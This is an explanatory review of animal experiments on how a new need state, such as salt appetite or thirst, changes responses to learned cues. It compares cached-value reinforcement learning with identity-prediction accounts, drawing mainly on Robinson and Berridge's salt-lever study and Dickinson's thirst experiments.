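# What need-state revaluation experiments in animals show about how learned values extend to untried states

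## How a change of need tests what an animal has learned

Need-state revaluation experiments test what an animal has learned by changing what its body needs after training. An experimenter might teach a hungry rat that pressing a lever brings sugar water, then make the rat thirsty and see whether it presses more. Psychologists have run these experiments since the middle of the twentieth century, and neuroscientists and computer scientists now use the results to choose between theories of how a brain stores value.

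Two of the best-known results seem to conflict. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats to avoid a metal lever that signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water. When drugs then made the rats crave salt for the first time, they went straight to the lever and nibbled it, before tasting any salt in their new condition. Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson found no such immediate change in hungry rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar water. Once thirsty, these rats pressed no more than rats that had worked for dry food pellets, unless they had already drunk the sugar water while thirsty. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) summarise Dickinson and Dawson's experiments in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*.

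### Cues and actions

An outcome is the event an animal learns to expect, such as a squirt of salt water or a food pellet, and a cue is a signal that comes before it. In Pavlovian learning, the animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome, and the outcome arrives whatever the animal does. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) gives the example of a light (a conditioned stimulus) followed by a shock (an unconditioned stimulus). After enough pairings, the light alone makes the heart beat faster. In instrumental learning, the animal learns that an action, such as pressing a lever, produces the outcome.

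Both experiments above used a lever, but for different purposes. In the salt experiment, the lever was a cue. It slid out of the wall before the squirt came through a tube in the rat's mouth, and pressing it had no effect. In the thirst experiment, the animal had to press the lever to get sugar water.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, treat this indifference to consequences as the distinguishing feature of a Pavlovian response. The rats that backed away from the salt lever gained nothing by it, and would probably have kept backing away even if that had brought them more salt. Such responses spare an animal from having to learn by trial and error which of many actions suits food or danger, but they can persist even when they are wrong in a particular case.

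Real experiments mix the two kinds of learning. A rat that earns sugar water in a box also learns to expect sugar water there, so the box becomes a cue. One remedy is to train two actions for two outcomes in the same box and compare them, as Dickinson and Dawson did with a lever and a hanging chain, because any effect of the box applies to both actions. Niv, Dayan and Joel (2006), in *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior*, could train only one action because they wanted to produce habits, and training two actions tends to prevent habits. They instead put their rats in the box for three twenty-minute sessions with no lever and no sugar water, to wear away the expectation that the box had come to produce.

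Experiments also differ in what they measure. Approaching, nibbling and pressing show "wanting", or incentive salience, which is the pull that a cue or outcome exerts on behaviour. The term does not mean a conscious wish. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to a taste, which researchers score in rats from the face and tongue. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws when it tastes sugar, and gapes when it tastes very strong salt.

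### Learn, change the need, test without the outcome

A need state is a bodily condition, such as hunger, thirst or lack of sodium, that changes what an outcome is worth to an animal. The main example here is salt appetite, the strong desire for salt that comes with lack of sodium. Drugs and hormones can produce the same desire by mimicking that lack.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, put the dependence on need into a formula. The body has a set point for each quantity it regulates, and the drive, d, is the distance between its present state and that set point. The reward of an outcome is the amount by which the outcome shrinks the distance:

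r = d(H) − d(H + K)

where H is the state of the body and K is what the outcome adds to it. Suppose a squirt of salt water adds two units of sodium. For a rat already at its set point the distance grows from 0 to 2, and the reward is −2. For a rat two units short the distance falls from 2 to 0, and the same squirt is worth +2. A rat presumably judges the squirt by taste and not by counting sodium, so the arithmetic is a simplification, but it shows how one outcome can change sign while nothing about the outcome changes. The formula fixes what the squirt is worth when it arrives. It leaves open whether the rat can anticipate that worth from the cue.

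Revaluation experiments test what an animal has learned in three steps. The animal learns, the experimenter changes the value of the outcome, and then the experimenter tests the animal without delivering that outcome. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes a common version. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray for a pellet. The experimenter makes the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill of them or by pairing them with illness, and then returns the rats to the lever.

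The experimenter withholds pellets during the test because a single one could teach the rat the new value. Psychologists call a test without outcomes an extinction test. An animal gradually stops responding to a cue or an action that no longer produces an outcome, so the earliest responses are the most informative. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, treats behaviour on the first presentation after the change as the hallmark of control by the goal.

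Some experimenters let the animal consume the outcome in the new need state, a procedure called retasting. Incentive learning is learning what an outcome is worth in a given need state by consuming it in that state. This experience can come before or after training.

### Why a stored value stays behind

Reinforcement learning, the computational theory of learning from reward, supplies a simple account of what an animal might bring to the test. It defines the value V of a situation s as the total reward the animal can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

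V(sₜ) = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.81.

The animal cannot observe this sum in advance and has to estimate it. Temporal-difference learning, a method that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 1988, builds the estimate step by step:

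δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

The prediction error δ is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on slightly more information. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next moment. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference each experience removes. Because the update uses the estimate for the next moment, value spreads backwards in time. A tone that regularly came before the lever would take on much of the lever's value, although salt never directly followed the tone. The method produces a cached value, which is a stored estimate of worth with no record of which outcome produced it.

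Suppose a lever signals a salt squirt worth −2, the lever's value starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. For simplicity, the lever and the squirt are treated as a single moment with nothing of value after it, so the middle term of the prediction error is zero.

| Event | Reward | Prediction error | Cached value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pairing | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Second pairing | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
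| Third pairing | −2 | −0.5 | −1.75 |
| Need changes, lever appears | none yet | none yet | −1.75 |
| First retasting | +2 | +3.75 | 0.125 |
| Second retasting | +2 | +1.875 | 1.06 |

The squirt would now be worth +2, but the cached value is still −1.75 when the lever first appears, because it rises only when the rat tastes the salt again. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion about the real experiment in *Reward Bases*. They argue that if rats learned only by temporal-difference learning, salt-deprived rats would keep avoiding the lever until they received salt and found it unexpectedly good.

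During an extinction test, each appearance of the lever without a squirt counts as a reward of zero, which at this learning rate halves the cached value, from −1.75 to −0.875 and then to about −0.44. Avoidance should therefore fade over the test, but it should not turn into attraction, however many of these trials the rat receives.

### What each account predicts for the first test

Robinson and Berridge used an arrangement in which a rat learns to associate one lever with salt, one with sugar and one with nothing. The rat avoids the salt lever, approaches the sugar lever and ignores the third. The experimenter then induces salt appetite and presents each lever alone. If behaviour rests on cached values, the rat should treat all three levers as before.

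A second possibility is general arousal. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull held that needs feed a common drive, which energises whatever an animal is already inclined to do. Lopez and colleagues draw from this the traditional prediction that performance should follow the degree of deprivation directly, even if the animal has not experienced the outcome in the new state. Applied strictly, Hull's idea implies that the rat should both retreat from the salt lever and nibble the sugar lever more vigorously. A looser version, in which arousal makes everything more attractive, implies that the rat should be drawn to all three levers, so neither version predicts a change specific to salt.

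The remaining account gives the rat an identity prediction, an expectation of which outcome is coming (saltiness), not of how good or bad it will be. Dayan and Berridge argue that the rat needs this prediction to apply the change to the right lever, but that the prediction is not enough, because a rat that expected saltiness and then relied on its memory of how saltiness had been would recall only disgust. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) note in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* that theories which predict specific outcomes often assume, as cached-value theories do, that the next encounter with a reward will be worth roughly what earlier ones were. The rat therefore also needs an evaluation rule, which turns the predicted outcome and the current need into a present value. The rule may be innate, learned or, in a machine, programmed, and the drive formula above is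 one example. With such a rule, the rat should change its behaviour towards the salt lever but not towards the others.

Niv and colleagues describe a complication called generalisation decrement. The need an animal feels during training is part of the setting in which it learns, so any change of need makes the test less like the training and may weaken the learned response.

| Account | Salt lever | Sugar lever | Lever for nothing |
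|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | avoidance continues | approach continues | indifference continues |
| General arousal | response changes | response changes | response may change |
| Generalisation decrement | avoidance weakens | approach weakens | indifference continues |
| Identity prediction with evaluation rule | avoidance becomes approach | approach continues | indifference continues |

The comparison levers matter because an immediate change in responding may not be specific to one prediction. In *Model-Free and Model-Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning* (2026), people's startle and skin responses to a threatening cue rose as soon as they had reason to expect the strong unpleasant stimulus again, before any new pairing. A purely cached value cannot explain that rise. But in two of the experiments, responses also rose to the safe cue, which had never come with the stimulus, so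 the immediate rise alone could not show that people had revalued one particular prediction.

The direction of the change also matters. Most early work on strongly trained habits made hungry animals full. Niv and colleagues observe that this shift cannot separate the explanations, because the outcome is worth less, general drive is lower and the setting has changed, all of which should reduce responding. Some newer findings have the same problem. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that feeding rats to satiety quickly reduced the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, when a food cue appeared. The fall required no new pairing of cue and food, which counts against a fixed cached value, but a general loss of drive could also produce it.

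Niv and colleagues therefore tried other shifts, after fifteen sessions of lever training. Rats that went from hunger to thirst pressed less in extinction than rats that stayed hungry, although both groups drank similar amounts of the sugar solution when they had free access to it. Because the solution was relevant to both needs, generalisation decrement explains the difference better than a loss in the solution's value. Shifting rats from no deprivation to thirst did not change how much they pressed, whether they had worked for solution or for dry pellets. The researchers attribute these results to general drive and generalisation decrement acting together. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because the first experiment compared only six rats with seven, and two opposing influences that cancel out are hard to distinguish from no influence.

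A reversal from avoidance to approach is easier to interpret than a change in the strength of a response. Weakening an avoidance response can eliminate it, and energising it can make it stronger, but neither would make the animal approach.

### Three ways for a situation to be new

Everything so far assumes that the animal has had no chance to learn the cue's value under the test need. Suppose a rat stores a separate cached value for each cue in each need state. If it has met the outcome under the test need before, it can look up the right value and change its behaviour immediately, without evaluating anything new. How much a test can show therefore depends on exactly what was new to the animal, and there are three possibilities.

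A rat that has never tasted salt cannot have learned that a lever predicts saltiness. It may still respond appropriately to its first taste, because evolution can build in the value of some outcomes. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) calls these outcomes innate incentives and notes that the value of some, such as food, depends on the animal's current motivational state.

This kind of test pairs a familiar outcome with a need the animal has never felt. Robinson and Berridge chose salt deficiency because it is common in wild animals but not in laboratory rats, so before the experiment the rats should never have tasted salt while deficient in it. Hunger and satiety would be harder to use because, as Dayan and Berridge remark, a rat has probably eaten while nearly full at the end of many large meals. The salt need may not have been entirely new, however. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive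 Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, suggests that the rats may sometimes have run slightly short of salt and that their ordinary feed probably tasted a little salty, so they could have generalised from mild cases to an extreme one. Byrnes does not think this is the most likely explanation but considers it worth checking.

An animal may know both an outcome and a need but never have experienced the outcome under that need. Lopez and colleagues isolated this case. Before any lever training, all their rats alternated for six days between thirst and free access to water. Half received the flavoured solution that would later serve as the reward only on thirsty days, and the other half only on days when they had drunk freely. Every rat therefore knew both conditions and the solution, and the groups differed only in which condition they had tasted it in.

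Most of the animal experiments involve a need the animal has never felt, a familiar outcome it has never experienced under the tested need, or both. The salt experiment involves both, since an animal that has never lacked sodium cannot have tasted salt while lacking it. In the thirst experiment, the rats had been thirsty before and knew the sugar water well, but had never drunk it while thirsty. This makes the conflict between the two results more surprising, because the rats adjusted at once in the salt experiment, where more was new to them.

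## Early experiments on salt learned about before it was needed

In 1936 Curt Richter, who founded the study of salt appetite, removed the adrenal glands of laboratory rats and let them choose between water and a 1% salt solution. The rats immediately began drinking more salt solution than water. Rats without adrenal glands keep losing sodium in their urine, and *Neuroendocrine Factors in Salt Appetite* (Stellar and Epstein, 1991) credits the appetite with keeping Richter's animals alive.

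Richter's rats had the salt in front of them and only had to drink it. Later experimenters removed the salt and tested whether a rat that needed it could use what it had learned about salt before the need arose.

### What a lack of sodium does

Sodium holds water in the fluid outside the body's cells, including the blood, so an animal that loses sodium also loses fluid. Rowland (2023), in *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, explains that the kidneys recover more than 99% of the fluid they filter but cannot reduce the loss of sodium to zero. The animal must therefore eventually eat sodium to replace what it loses.

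When sodium runs low, the kidneys release renin, an enzyme that starts the production of the hormone angiotensin II. Angiotensin II causes the adrenal glands to release another hormone, aldosterone, which makes the kidneys hold on to sodium. Both hormones also act on the brain. Stouffer (2006), in *The Neurobiology of Latent Learning in the Rat using Salt Appetite*, describes experiments in which doses of the two hormones that were too small to have any effect alone produced a strong salt appetite when given together. The hormones cause this appetite even in a rat that has lost no sodium. But aldosterone cannot be essential to the appetite, because Richter's rats had no adrenal glands to make it.

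A diet almost free of sodium produces the appetite in a week or more. Most experimenters now speed this up with furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete sodium, and keep the rats on the same diet for the next 24 hours. Rowland gives these measurements from separate groups of female rats:

| Hours after furosemide | Aldosterone (pg/ml) | Renin activity (ng/ml per hour) | Salt solution drunk in one hour (ml) |
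|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no injection) | 220 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 510 | 33 | 4 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 14 | 6 |
| 24 | 1,050 | 10 | 10 |

Nearly all the sodium loss occurs in the first two hours, but the appetite takes a day to develop fully. Neither hormone measure closely follows the appetite. The rats also take in more sodium than they lost, since furosemide removes about 2 milliequivalents and 10 ml of this solution contains about 3. The drive formula of Yoshida and colleagues, in which salt stops being rewarding once the body is back at its set point, is therefore only an approximation here. Rowland notes that the excess disappears when the rats have to work for their salt.

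Taste reduces a rat's appetite for salt more than the arrival of sodium in the body does, at least for the first few hours. In an experiment that Rowland describes, sodium-depleted rats were given enough salt to cover their shortage, either by mouth or through a tube into the stomach. In a later drinking test, the rats that had tasted the salt drank about 2 ml of salt solution. Rats given it by tube drank about 3 ml when tested up to four hours after the dose, and rats given none drank 5 ml. A shortage of sodium also seems to change how salt tastes without any learning. Stouffer cites a 1984 study by Berridge and colleagues in which rats with normal sodium levels reacted to salt with a mixture of licking and gaping. The first time they were short of sodium, they only licked. The rat therefore appears to have an innate rule for evaluating salt that is already in its mouth.

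Laboratory rats should never have needed this rule, because ordinary chow contains plenty of sodium. Byrnes's suggestion that they might sometimes have run slightly short is harder to rule out, but an experiment in Rowland's review is relevant. Rats raised on chow went without food for a day and ended up about 1 milliequivalent short of sodium, but they took only 0.2 milliequivalents in the first hour when offered salt solution. Rowland infers that rats tolerate shortages of up to about this size. Everyday fluctuations are therefore unlikely to have given the rats much practice at seeking salt, although a rat might detect a mild need without drinking salt in response.

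### Pressing a lever for salty water

Experimenters can teach a rat about salt before it needs any by making it thirsty, so that it drinks a weak salt solution for the water. Psychologists call the result latent learning, a term Hugh Blodgett introduced in 1929 for learning that has no effect on behaviour until circumstances make it useful. Blodgett's rats had explored a maze before it contained any food. When an animal learns about an outcome that does not serve its current need, such as salt during thirst, psychologists usually call it irrelevant-incentive learning.

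Krieckhaus and Wolf published the first of the salt experiments covered here in 1968. They trained some rats to press a bar for water and others for salt solution, then made the rats sodium-deficient and tested them in extinction. According to Stouffer, the rats that had worked for salt were slower to stop pressing.

Khavari and Eisman tested in 1971 whether the salt solution had been a better reward during training, which would have made these rats keep pressing longer in any condition. They used sucrose, which rats like whether or not they need it. Rats that had worked for sucrose pressed no longer than the others when no rats lacked any of the liquids. Rats pressed longer only when they lacked what they had worked for. Coldwell and Tordoff later used the same kind of task with calcium, so the ability is not confined to sodium.

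Krieckhaus and Wolf's design cannot separate two explanations for why the rats pressed, because the place where they got salt and the action that produced it always went together. The rats may have reasoned, as a person might, that they needed salt and that pressing produced it. Or the box itself may have become a cue for salt, and expecting salt may have made the rats more active at the one thing they had practised there.

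### Whether the rats knew what pressing produced

Dickinson and Nicholas (1983), in *Irrelevant Incentive Learning during Instrumental Conditioning*, ran four experiments to separate them. The first repeated the basic result with better controls. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever, some for a solution containing sodium and some for one without it. When the researchers induced salt appetite and tested the rats in extinction, the sodium group pressed faster than the other group, but it did not when the rats were instead deprived of food or water.

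This pattern counts against general arousal as an explanation. Both groups had learned to press, so arousal should have affected them alike. The effect depended on whether the training outcome matched the need at test, so the rats must have retained something about which solution they had received.

In the other three experiments, every rat received two solutions, one for pressing a lever and one regardless of what it did. For some rats the lever produced sodium, and for others sodium was the solution that came regardless. All the rats therefore learned to press and tasted sodium in the same box, but they differed in whether pressing had produced it.

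We can interpret the comparison by treating a rat's pressing rate as the sum b + c + p, where b is the rate at which it would press without any expectation of salt, c is the increase from expecting salt in the box, and p is the further increase from knowing that pressing produces it.

| What the rat received in training | Expected rate of pressing under salt appetite |
|---|---|
| Sodium for pressing | b + c + p |
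| Another solution for pressing, no sodium | b |
| Sodium for pressing, another solution free | b + c + p |
| Another solution for pressing, sodium free | b + c |

The first experiment compared the top two rows and showed that c and p together are greater than zero, but not how much each contributes. The later experiments compared the bottom two rows, where the box terms cancel and only p remains. If the rats pressed because they knew that pressing produced salt, those that had obtained sodium by pressing should have pressed more.

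Dickinson and Nicholas found no convincing evidence that working for sodium made rats press more later. Rats that had received sodium without working for it pressed about as much as rats that had worked for it, whether the two solutions alternated within a session or between sessions. If p is close to zero, the effect in the first experiment must have come mostly from c, meaning that the rats had learned to associate salt with the box or something in it, such as the sight of the lever.

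A rat in this position can press without knowing that pressing is useful, because the place where salt used to come attracts it more strongly now that it needs salt. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, later described this as one of two routes by which needs influence actions. The surroundings become associated with the outcome through Pavlovian learning, and this association motivates whatever action the animal performs there.

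The argument relies on finding no difference between the groups, which is weaker evidence than finding one. A small effect of p could have escaped notice. The sum also assumes that free sodium and earned sodium create equally strong expectations in the box. If free sodium created a stronger one, the larger c in the group that received it could have hidden a real p in the group that earned sodium.

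In 1986, Dickinson varied the schedule on which rats earned their solution. On a ratio schedule, the lever pays out after a certain number of presses, so faster pressing brings more reward. On an interval schedule, it pays out for the first press after a certain time has passed, so extra presses gain almost nothing. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams had found in 1983 that pairing the outcome with illness affected pressing after ratio training but had no detectable effect after interval training. This suggests that interval-trained rats were not pressing with the outcome in mind.

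If the salt effect depended on knowing what pressing produces, interval training should weaken it too. Dickinson trained thirsty rats on either an interval or a ratio schedule to press for a sodium or potassium solution, then gave them a salt appetite. Potassium is a good comparison because sodium-depleted animals reject it. The sodium rats pressed faster than the potassium rats, and the relative difference was as large after interval training as after ratio training. In a second experiment, Dickinson introduced sodium only once the rats were pressing steadily, and the schedule again made little difference. Unlike the 1983 comparison of earned and free sodium, this evidence does not depend on the two being equivalent, so it makes the case for the box considerably stronger.

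One of Dickinson's results is harder to explain. The sodium rats pressed faster when tested one day after training, but not eight days after. They may have forgotten about the salt, though rats in a different kind of experiment remembered for two weeks where salt had been.

The experiments with illness show that rats can learn what an action produces, at least after ratio training. But the salt experiments suggest that a new need did not act through this knowledge to change the value of pressing. This removes some of the apparent conflict with Dickinson and Dawson's thirst experiment, which compared lever and chain and so cancelled any pull from the box. In the early salt experiments, that pull could still raise pressing.

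### Places and flavours that had come with salt

If surroundings alone can lead a rat to expect salt, the rat should show this without a lever to press. Stouffer and White (2005) tested this in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, using an apparatus with two main compartments, one striped with a wire-mesh floor and the other black with wood chips. Stouffer's thesis describes the procedure. Thirsty rats spent half an hour a day confined in one of the compartments, where they could drink salt solution in one and water in the other, until they had visited each four times. The salt solution was mild (12.5 mg per ml, roughly a third as salty as seawater), and the researchers chose this strength because rats drank it as readily as water.

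Some of the rats then ate a low-sodium diet for two weeks. In the test, each rat could move freely between the compartments for 20 minutes with nothing to drink in either. The sodium-deprived rats spent more time where the salt had been, while rats that were only thirsty spent more time where the water had been. The sodium-deprived rats that later drank the most salt in their home cages also tended to have the strongest preference for the salt side.

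Two other groups had drunk water in both compartments. They showed no preference, whether or not they were short of sodium, so the need itself did not make rats prefer stripes or wood chips. Each of the four groups started with only twelve rats, and the preferences were moderate.

A second experiment used furosemide and gave the same result. The researchers then swapped the conditions. They let all the rats recover for a week, gave them one more visit to each compartment with its usual drink, and made the previously undepleted rats short of sodium while leaving the others merely thirsty. Each group had about ten rats. The preferences reversed, and the newly depleted rats, which had favoured the water side, now favoured the salt side. These rats had never tasted salt while short of sodium, so a value learned under that need cannot explain the change.

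The reversal lasted only for the first ten minutes of the test, so preferences measured over the full 20 minutes were weak. Stouffer suggests that the reversal ended because of extinction.

Stouffer's other experiments show that the result depends heavily on the training. Twelve thirsty rats that visited each compartment twice instead of four times had no preference when they later became short of sodium. Stouffer included them to show that salt is not rewarding to a rat that does not need it. But apart from the shorter training, they were treated much like the rats that did show a preference, so this kind of latent learning may simply take more than two pairings.

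According to Stouffer, rats that were already short of sodium during training, by contrast, preferred the salt compartment even if they were no longer short of it in the test. A cached value would produce this preference, because the compartment would have gained its value when the rats needed salt and kept it after the need had gone. The rats' state during training thus seems to determine whether their choice in this apparatus reflects a cached value or an expectation of salt that depends on current need.

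The rats were thirsty during training, so they may have had a slight need for salt while they were learning, and the salt may not have been irrelevant to them. Going without water reduces the fluid outside the cells, and Rowland describes a loss of that fluid, together with its sodium, as the most natural trigger of salt appetite. Any such need cannot have been large in Stouffer and White's rats, which drank no more salt solution than water in training and preferred the water compartment when they were only thirsty.

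Fudim's 1978 experiments used flavours in place of compartments. Rats first drank a flavour mixed with salt and later received the flavour alone when they were short of sodium. Zhang and colleagues report that in these experiments, and in similar ones by Rescorla and Freberg, rats sought out and selectively drank the flavour that had come with salt, even if they had never tasted salt while short of sodium. Researchers have since found the same preference with almond, sour citric acid and bitter quinine.

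A flavour is a much more specific cue than a box, and a general increase in activity cannot explain a preference for one drink over another. The rats must have remembered which flavour went with saltiness. But because they tasted the flavour and the salt in the same mouthful, they might have remembered the two as a single taste and later treated the flavour alone as a weak version of it. That would still be a memory of the salt's identity, but a looser one than an expectation that one event will follow another.

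### Attraction and disgust

By 2005, there was good evidence that a new need for salt could change how rats responded to places, flavours and levers that had been paired with it. It was less clear whether the cues themselves had become attractive. A rat that stays in a striped compartment may be drawn to the stripes, or it may be searching for a missing bottle. Dayan and Berridge describe a related uncertainty about whether such rats were only trying to relieve an unpleasant state or whether the cues had become "wanted" in their own right. Lever pressing does not settle the matter, because the rats had both seen the lever when salt came and learned to press it. To find out whether a cue attracts a rat, an experimenter needs an object that the rat can approach but has no practical reason to touch.

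The change of value in the early studies was also fairly small. Thirsty rats drank the weak solutions willingly, so the cues for salt began as neutral or mildly good. One experiment, by Stricker and Wilson in 1970, hinted that salt appetite could overcome a learned aversion to salt solution. Stouffer reports that once short of sodium, rats with the aversion drank as much of the solution as rats without it. But these rats could respond directly to the taste of the solution as they drank. Nobody in these studies taught rats to avoid a cue because it signalled disgusting salt and then tested the cue alone under a new need, as Robinson and Berridge did in 2013.

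## Rats attracted on first test to a cue for disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge used a lever that a rat could easily reach but had no practical reason to touch. Their solution was much stronger than the earlier experimenters', with 9% sodium chloride, as much as the Dead Sea and about three times as much as ordinary seawater. Rats will not usually drink anything so salty, so the researchers squirted it into the rats' mouths through surgically implanted tubes.

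### How the experiment worked

The behavioural study used twelve female rats and three levers. The salt and sugar levers came out of opposite walls, each with its own sound, such as a tone, and the third lever signalled nothing. The sugar solution was 17%. According to Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, the salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the squirt of salt solution came as the lever withdrew.

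The rats received at least 50 pairings of a lever with salt before their need changed. They soon learned to turn away when the salt lever appeared, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall until it was gone.

On day 11 the researchers tested the rats in their normal condition. They then injected the rats with furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, a hormone that acts much like aldosterone, and let the salt appetite develop overnight. They tested the rats again on day 13. The need took many hours to build up, so "Instant" in the paper's title describes the rats' response when they met the lever again.

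In the first half of both test days, the levers appeared without any solution, and in the second half the solutions followed as in training. The first half of day 13 was the critical extinction test, because the rats had not yet tasted the strong salt in their new condition. The researchers filmed the tests and scored them in slow motion, counting each approach, sniff and nibble and subtracting each act of avoidance.

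### What the rats did

Robinson and Berridge report that when the salt lever first came out on day 13, essentially all the rats went to it and were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it within a few seconds. Most had been some distance away just before. After that first appearance, every rat stayed within 8 cm of the lever. One rat went to the spot before the lever emerged, so the slot in the wall had probably become a cue as well.

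The rats also pressed the salt lever more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. But they had hardly touched it before, so almost any contact would have produced a large ratio. The switch from retreat to approach is therefore better evidence than the size of the increase.

The rats approached the sugar lever as much as before and still ignored the third lever. It is therefore unlikely that they were merely more active, or that rats craving salt will gnaw any lever in case it tastes salty. An identity prediction combined with an evaluation rule would produce this pattern.

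Over 80% of the rats also showed "liking" reactions to the salt lever, although nothing had entered their mouths. On day 11 the same lever had made them gape. The "liking" reactions came near the end of the lever's appearance, when the salt was due, which suggests that the rats were anticipating the taste, not just reacting to the lever as an object.

Nine of the twelve rats had earlier taken a screening test in which a different lever signalled a sugar pellet in a dish. In this kind of test, some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever, and others, called goal-trackers, go straight to the dish. Both types changed equally in the salt experiment, although one might expect only sign-trackers to find a salt lever attractive. But the salt experiment had no dish for goal-trackers to go to instead.

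In the second half of day 13 the rats tasted the salt. They made about forty times as many "liking" reactions to it as on any earlier day, and six times as many as they had just made to the lever alone. Disgust reactions fell by more than half but did not disappear. A separate drinking test that night confirmed their appetite for salt. The rats drank about 21 ml of a 3% salt solution, compared with less than 3 ml in their normal condition.

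Tasting the salt did not make the lever any more attractive. If the rats had been updating a cached value, their attraction should have changed most in this half of the test, after they found the salt unexpectedly good. Their attraction may already have been at its maximum, but if so, it reached that maximum before they retasted the salt.

Five days later, when the rats had recovered their sodium, the researchers again presented the lever without salt. The rats were much less attracted to it and partly returned to avoiding it. A single cached value would have kept the lever attractive, because the rats' latest squirts of strong salt had been pleasant. This result is less decisive than the one on day 13, since the rats had met the lever many times in their normal condition and could have stored a separate value for each state. They could also drink the weaker salt solution during those five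 days, and drank less of it as they recovered, so they had some chance to notice salt losing its appeal.

### Could the rats have learned the lever's new value?

Robinson and Berridge argue that learning cannot explain the result, because the need was new to the rats. They mean learning about value, since the rats had learned that the lever predicted salt. Their argument depends on how well the experiment excluded other influences.

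The experiment used only twelve rats, and the main analysis of the first presentation seems to have used fewer, because its degrees of freedom fit nine or ten animals. But the change was very consistent. If each rat had been equally likely to become more or less attracted to the lever, at least eleven of the twelve would have become more attracted only about three times in a thousand. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the direction of the change, though so few animals allow only a rough estimate of its size.

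All twelve rats received the injections, so the experiment also lacked a control group that went through the same series of tests without the new need. The sugar lever and the third lever partly make up for this, because the passage of time or the handling should have affected behaviour towards them too.

Robinson and Berridge raise another possibility. Throughout training, the rats had a sugar lever that they liked to nibble, and this may have taught them that levers are worth nibbling. The researchers reply that the rats did not start nibbling the third lever. That rules out a general attraction to levers, but the rats had already practised nibbling the sugar lever and could have used the same response when they suddenly expected something good from the salt lever. Experience with sugar might therefore explain why the attraction took the form of nibbling, but not why the rats were attracted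 to the salt lever. Training some rats with the salt lever alone would show whether the sugar lever had this effect.

A more fundamental objection is that the rats had learned about salt in everyday life. Robinson and Berridge call sodium deficiency "totally novel" for laboratory rats, but Zhang and colleagues, who included Berridge, had written more cautiously that laboratory animals almost never experience it. If rats do sometimes run slightly short of sodium, as Byrnes suggests, ordinary meals could have taught them that saltiness is good in that state. On this view, the lever got its value from past experience outside the experiment.

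Byrnes describes a case where this kind of generalisation may have misled experimenters. Hungry rats learned to work for very dilute sugar water. When the experimenters then made the rats thirsty, they adjusted at once, without first drinking the sugar water while thirsty. This is probably because it tastes much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

The same research gives a reason to doubt that everyday meals explain the salt result. A lifetime of drinking water when thirsty was apparently not enough for rats to infer that more concentrated sugar water would also quench thirst. The salt rats would have had to generalise much further, from a trace of salt in their food to a solution three times as salty as the sea, despite 50 or more recent, disgusting experiences of that solution.

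The rats would also have needed to notice the mild shortages, and the fasting experiment that Rowland reviewed suggests that small shortages have little effect on how much rats want salt. None of this fully rules out the objection. Researchers could test it by giving some young rats repeated mild salt shortages along with salty food, while always keeping others well supplied with salt. If everyday learning produces the attraction, the first group should show much more of it.

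The timing of the lever may limit how far the result applies. The salt arrived just as the lever withdrew. This cannot by itself explain the result, because a rat cannot learn from a short delay that a disgusting taste has become a good one. But Byrnes proposes that a rat's expectation of a specific bodily event, such as salt in the mouth, fades within seconds as the event becomes more distant. If so, an eight-second cue that ends with the squirt is close to the best possible arrangement for producing the effect. Robinson and Berridge did not test rats with a gap between the lever and the salt.

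They do give an example from the wild of a much more distant cue. Elephants in Kenya that have chewed salty rock in a volcanic cave reportedly follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain to find more. But the elephants have probably eaten this rock when they were short of sodium, so they could have learned the smell's value in the ordinary way.

### Which brain regions were active

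To see which brain regions the lever engaged, Robinson and Berridge used another 21 rats and measured Fos, a protein that many neurons make after a period of strong activity. Researchers can stain brain slices afterwards and count the cells that contain it. One of four groups saw the salt lever while newly short of sodium, another was short of sodium but saw no lever, a third tasted salt while short of sodium, and the fourth remained in its normal condition.

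The table gives the increase in Fos over the normal group. A dash means that the paper does not report an increase.

| Region | Short of sodium, saw lever | Short of sodium only | Short of sodium, tasted salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens, front of medial shell | 1,700% | – | over 550% |
| Nucleus accumbens, core | raised | over 500% | over 525% |
| Ventral pallidum, front half | over 600% | – | over 260% |
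| Ventral tegmental area | over 450% | – | – |
| Infralimbic cortex | over 550% | over 250% | over 195% |

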